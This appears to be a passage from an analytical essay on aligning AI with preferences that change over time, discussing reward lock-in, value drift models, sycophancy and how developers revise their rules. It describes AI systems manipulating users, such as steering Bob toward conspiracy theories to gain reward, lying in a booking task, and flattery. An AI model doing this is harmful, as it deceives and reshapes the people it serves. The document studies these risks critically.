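Suppose the system receives whatever reward Bob would give at each moment. It loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one. Over ten steps, it gains a net 800 points by converting him. It has followed his feedback throughout, and Bob ends up satisfied, but he would have objected at the start.

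If the system instead always applies Bob's original preferences, it has no incentive to convert him. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Bob's case seems to favor trusting the earlier preference, while another of their examples favors the later one. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike the life. He would approve of the influence beforehand and regret it afterward, while Bob would object beforehand and approve afterward. A rule that always follows the earlier self protects Bob but makes Derek miserable, and a rule that always follows the later self spares Derek but fails to protect Bob.

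Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define the right behavior when preferences can change. Each either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe both unwanted influence and influence that seems desirable. Many people would approve if Bob had learned to enjoy vegetables instead of conspiracy theories, for example, so the formal description cannot settle which preferences should count.

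Fixed anchors are easiest to defend as safeguards when they protect people's ability to judge, as a rule against deceiving users does. In the booking experiment, the users' approval was based on a lie, and a fixed penalty for lying would have kept their feedback informative. A fixed anchor on a disputed political question is harder to defend because it replaces people's judgment.

### The cost of standing still

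A safeguard can do harm if circumstances change and it does not. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. Three things change over time: a person's values $V$, the assistant's picture of those values $M$, and the values $E$ that would suit current conditions best. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the rules are

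$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w_{\text{learn}}\,(E_t - V_t)$$

The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$. The person moves toward the assistant's picture at rate $\alpha$ and learns from experience at rate $w_{\text{learn}}$. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the person's values eventually trail behind them by a constant distance:

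$$E - V = \frac{v}{w_{\text{learn}}}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose conditions move by 0.01 per step and people learn at a rate of 0.1. People trail conditions by 0.1 without an assistant, and by 0.5 with an assistant whose influence is 0.2 and whose update rate is 0.05. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, the gap falls to 0.14, but if it never updates, the gap grows without limit.

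Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt to their users. User satisfaction would not reveal a failure to adapt, because people in the paper's model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not it suits their circumstances. A person and an assistant can therefore remain in close agreement while both fall behind the person's circumstances, a situation the researchers call a trust trap.

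But the model's creators can identify drift because they specified the correct answer, $E$, which gives the best values at each moment. A real developer does not have $E$, and the regress objection is about where that knowledge would come from. The assistants in the model also pull people only toward their own past values. An assistant that steered people toward whatever was easiest to satisfy might do more harm by adapting faster.

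Evidence that AI already narrows people's thinking is limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" to mean a population becoming confident in false beliefs because people and models keep learning from each other. In its simulations, beliefs became less varied before they became entrenched. In the WildChat conversations, the concepts in users' messages became less varied around the release of some new model versions, which the researchers consider partial support for their hypothesis. New versions may also have attracted different users or tasks, which would reduce variety even if no one's thinking had changed.

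### Slow revision in public

A developer can respond to the regress objection by revising its anchors one at a time. Each revision needs a fixed standard, but the standard can differ from one revision to the next, so no choice has to be permanent. In ordinary rounds, the developer could keep the labeling instructions fixed and let feedback change the model. Once a year, it could keep its method for choosing a public panel fixed and let the panel change the instructions. An outside body could occasionally review that method.

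OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution that later rulings interpret, and argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. But when a model's behavior shifts because users have pressed a button millions of times, there is no explicit change to object to. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could use its written rule against sycophancy to describe clearly what had gone wrong, but the rule did not prevent the mistake, because a published rule works as a check only if someone tests whether the model follows it.

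Slow revision could still lead to a result that nobody would have chosen at the start. Suppose use of a model moves public opinion by 1 percentage point between yearly revisions. Each panel would approve a small change that looked reasonable, and after 30 years opinion would have moved 30 points. The panels' votes would look the same whether people had changed their minds for good reasons or the model had gradually persuaded them.

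A developer could partly guard against this by comparing each version with the first one as well as the previous one, and by consulting people who have had little contact with AI. Such people may soon be hard to find. Among the returning PRISM participants, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19% in 2023 to 2% in 2025.

Slow, public revision therefore cannot guarantee improvement, but neither can most human institutions. It is a sufficient answer for someone who wants a realistic chance of finding and correcting mistakes, but the regress objection gives good reason to think that no procedure could prove every correction right. Whether it is sufficient also depends on who approves the revisions. At OpenAI, any staff member can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments gives final approval, while the public can comment but not vote.

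### Governing how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the main task is to govern how AI changes people's preferences, rather than to satisfy their current ones. It starts from the psychological claim that people's short-term wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and broad values often conflict. Asking about a preference can also change the answer. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent.

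If every way of asking people about their preferences influences those preferences to some degree, a developer can only choose what kind of influence to have. On this view, a good system leaves people with preferences that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to them on reflection.

This approach fits the evidence from user feedback well. A user may enjoy flattery in the moment but also want honest advice, and a thumbs-up measures only the enjoyment. A developer could test for this conflict by asking users about the same answer again a week later, when they know whether the advice worked.

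But the criteria for good influence are standards too, and someone has to apply them. Bob might sincerely endorse his belief in conspiracy theories on reflection. To discount that endorsement, the developer needs a view about which beliefs are well founded. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person should give weight to their past, present and future values. This resembles the weighted sum for a rater pool, with one person's earlier and later selves in place of groups, and it also leaves open who sets the weights.

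*Constructive Alignment* points out that societies already shape preferences on purpose, through moral education and campaigns against smoking. These examples show that deliberate influence can be acceptable, but schools and health agencies answer to governments that voters can replace. A company that deliberately shaped preferences without similar oversight would have more power than one that only chose its raters.

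### A fixed procedure or fixed values

Fixing a procedure may seem fairer than fixing a set of values. People who disagree about abortion can still accept the same election, partly because the losing side can try again. A fixed rule about how a chatbot discusses abortion gives the losing side no second chance. A procedure can also respond to problems its designers did not foresee.

However, procedures favor some outcomes over others. In the earlier example with three answers, the Borda count chose B, although A would have won every head-to-head vote. OpenAI's exercise required participants to read English and used prompts that the company had selected. OpenAI was also less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Each of these features could affect the result without anyone stating a view about the subject.

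A procedure can also undermine itself. A panel might vote to exclude a minority from future panels, or to let the model campaign for particular rules. To prevent this, the developer has to fix some values as well as the procedure, such as equal participation and a ban on manipulating the people who vote. These values are easier to justify than a fixed position on abortion, because people on both sides of that debate need them to be able to change the rules later.

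A fixed procedure is therefore less objectionable than fixed values on questions where people reasonably disagree, but only if its results bind the developer. If the developer can reject any result, its own values still decide the outcome and the procedure only collects advice. A company could give a panel real authority by naming the questions the panel will decide, publishing the limits in advance, and following the panel's decisions even when it would have decided differently.
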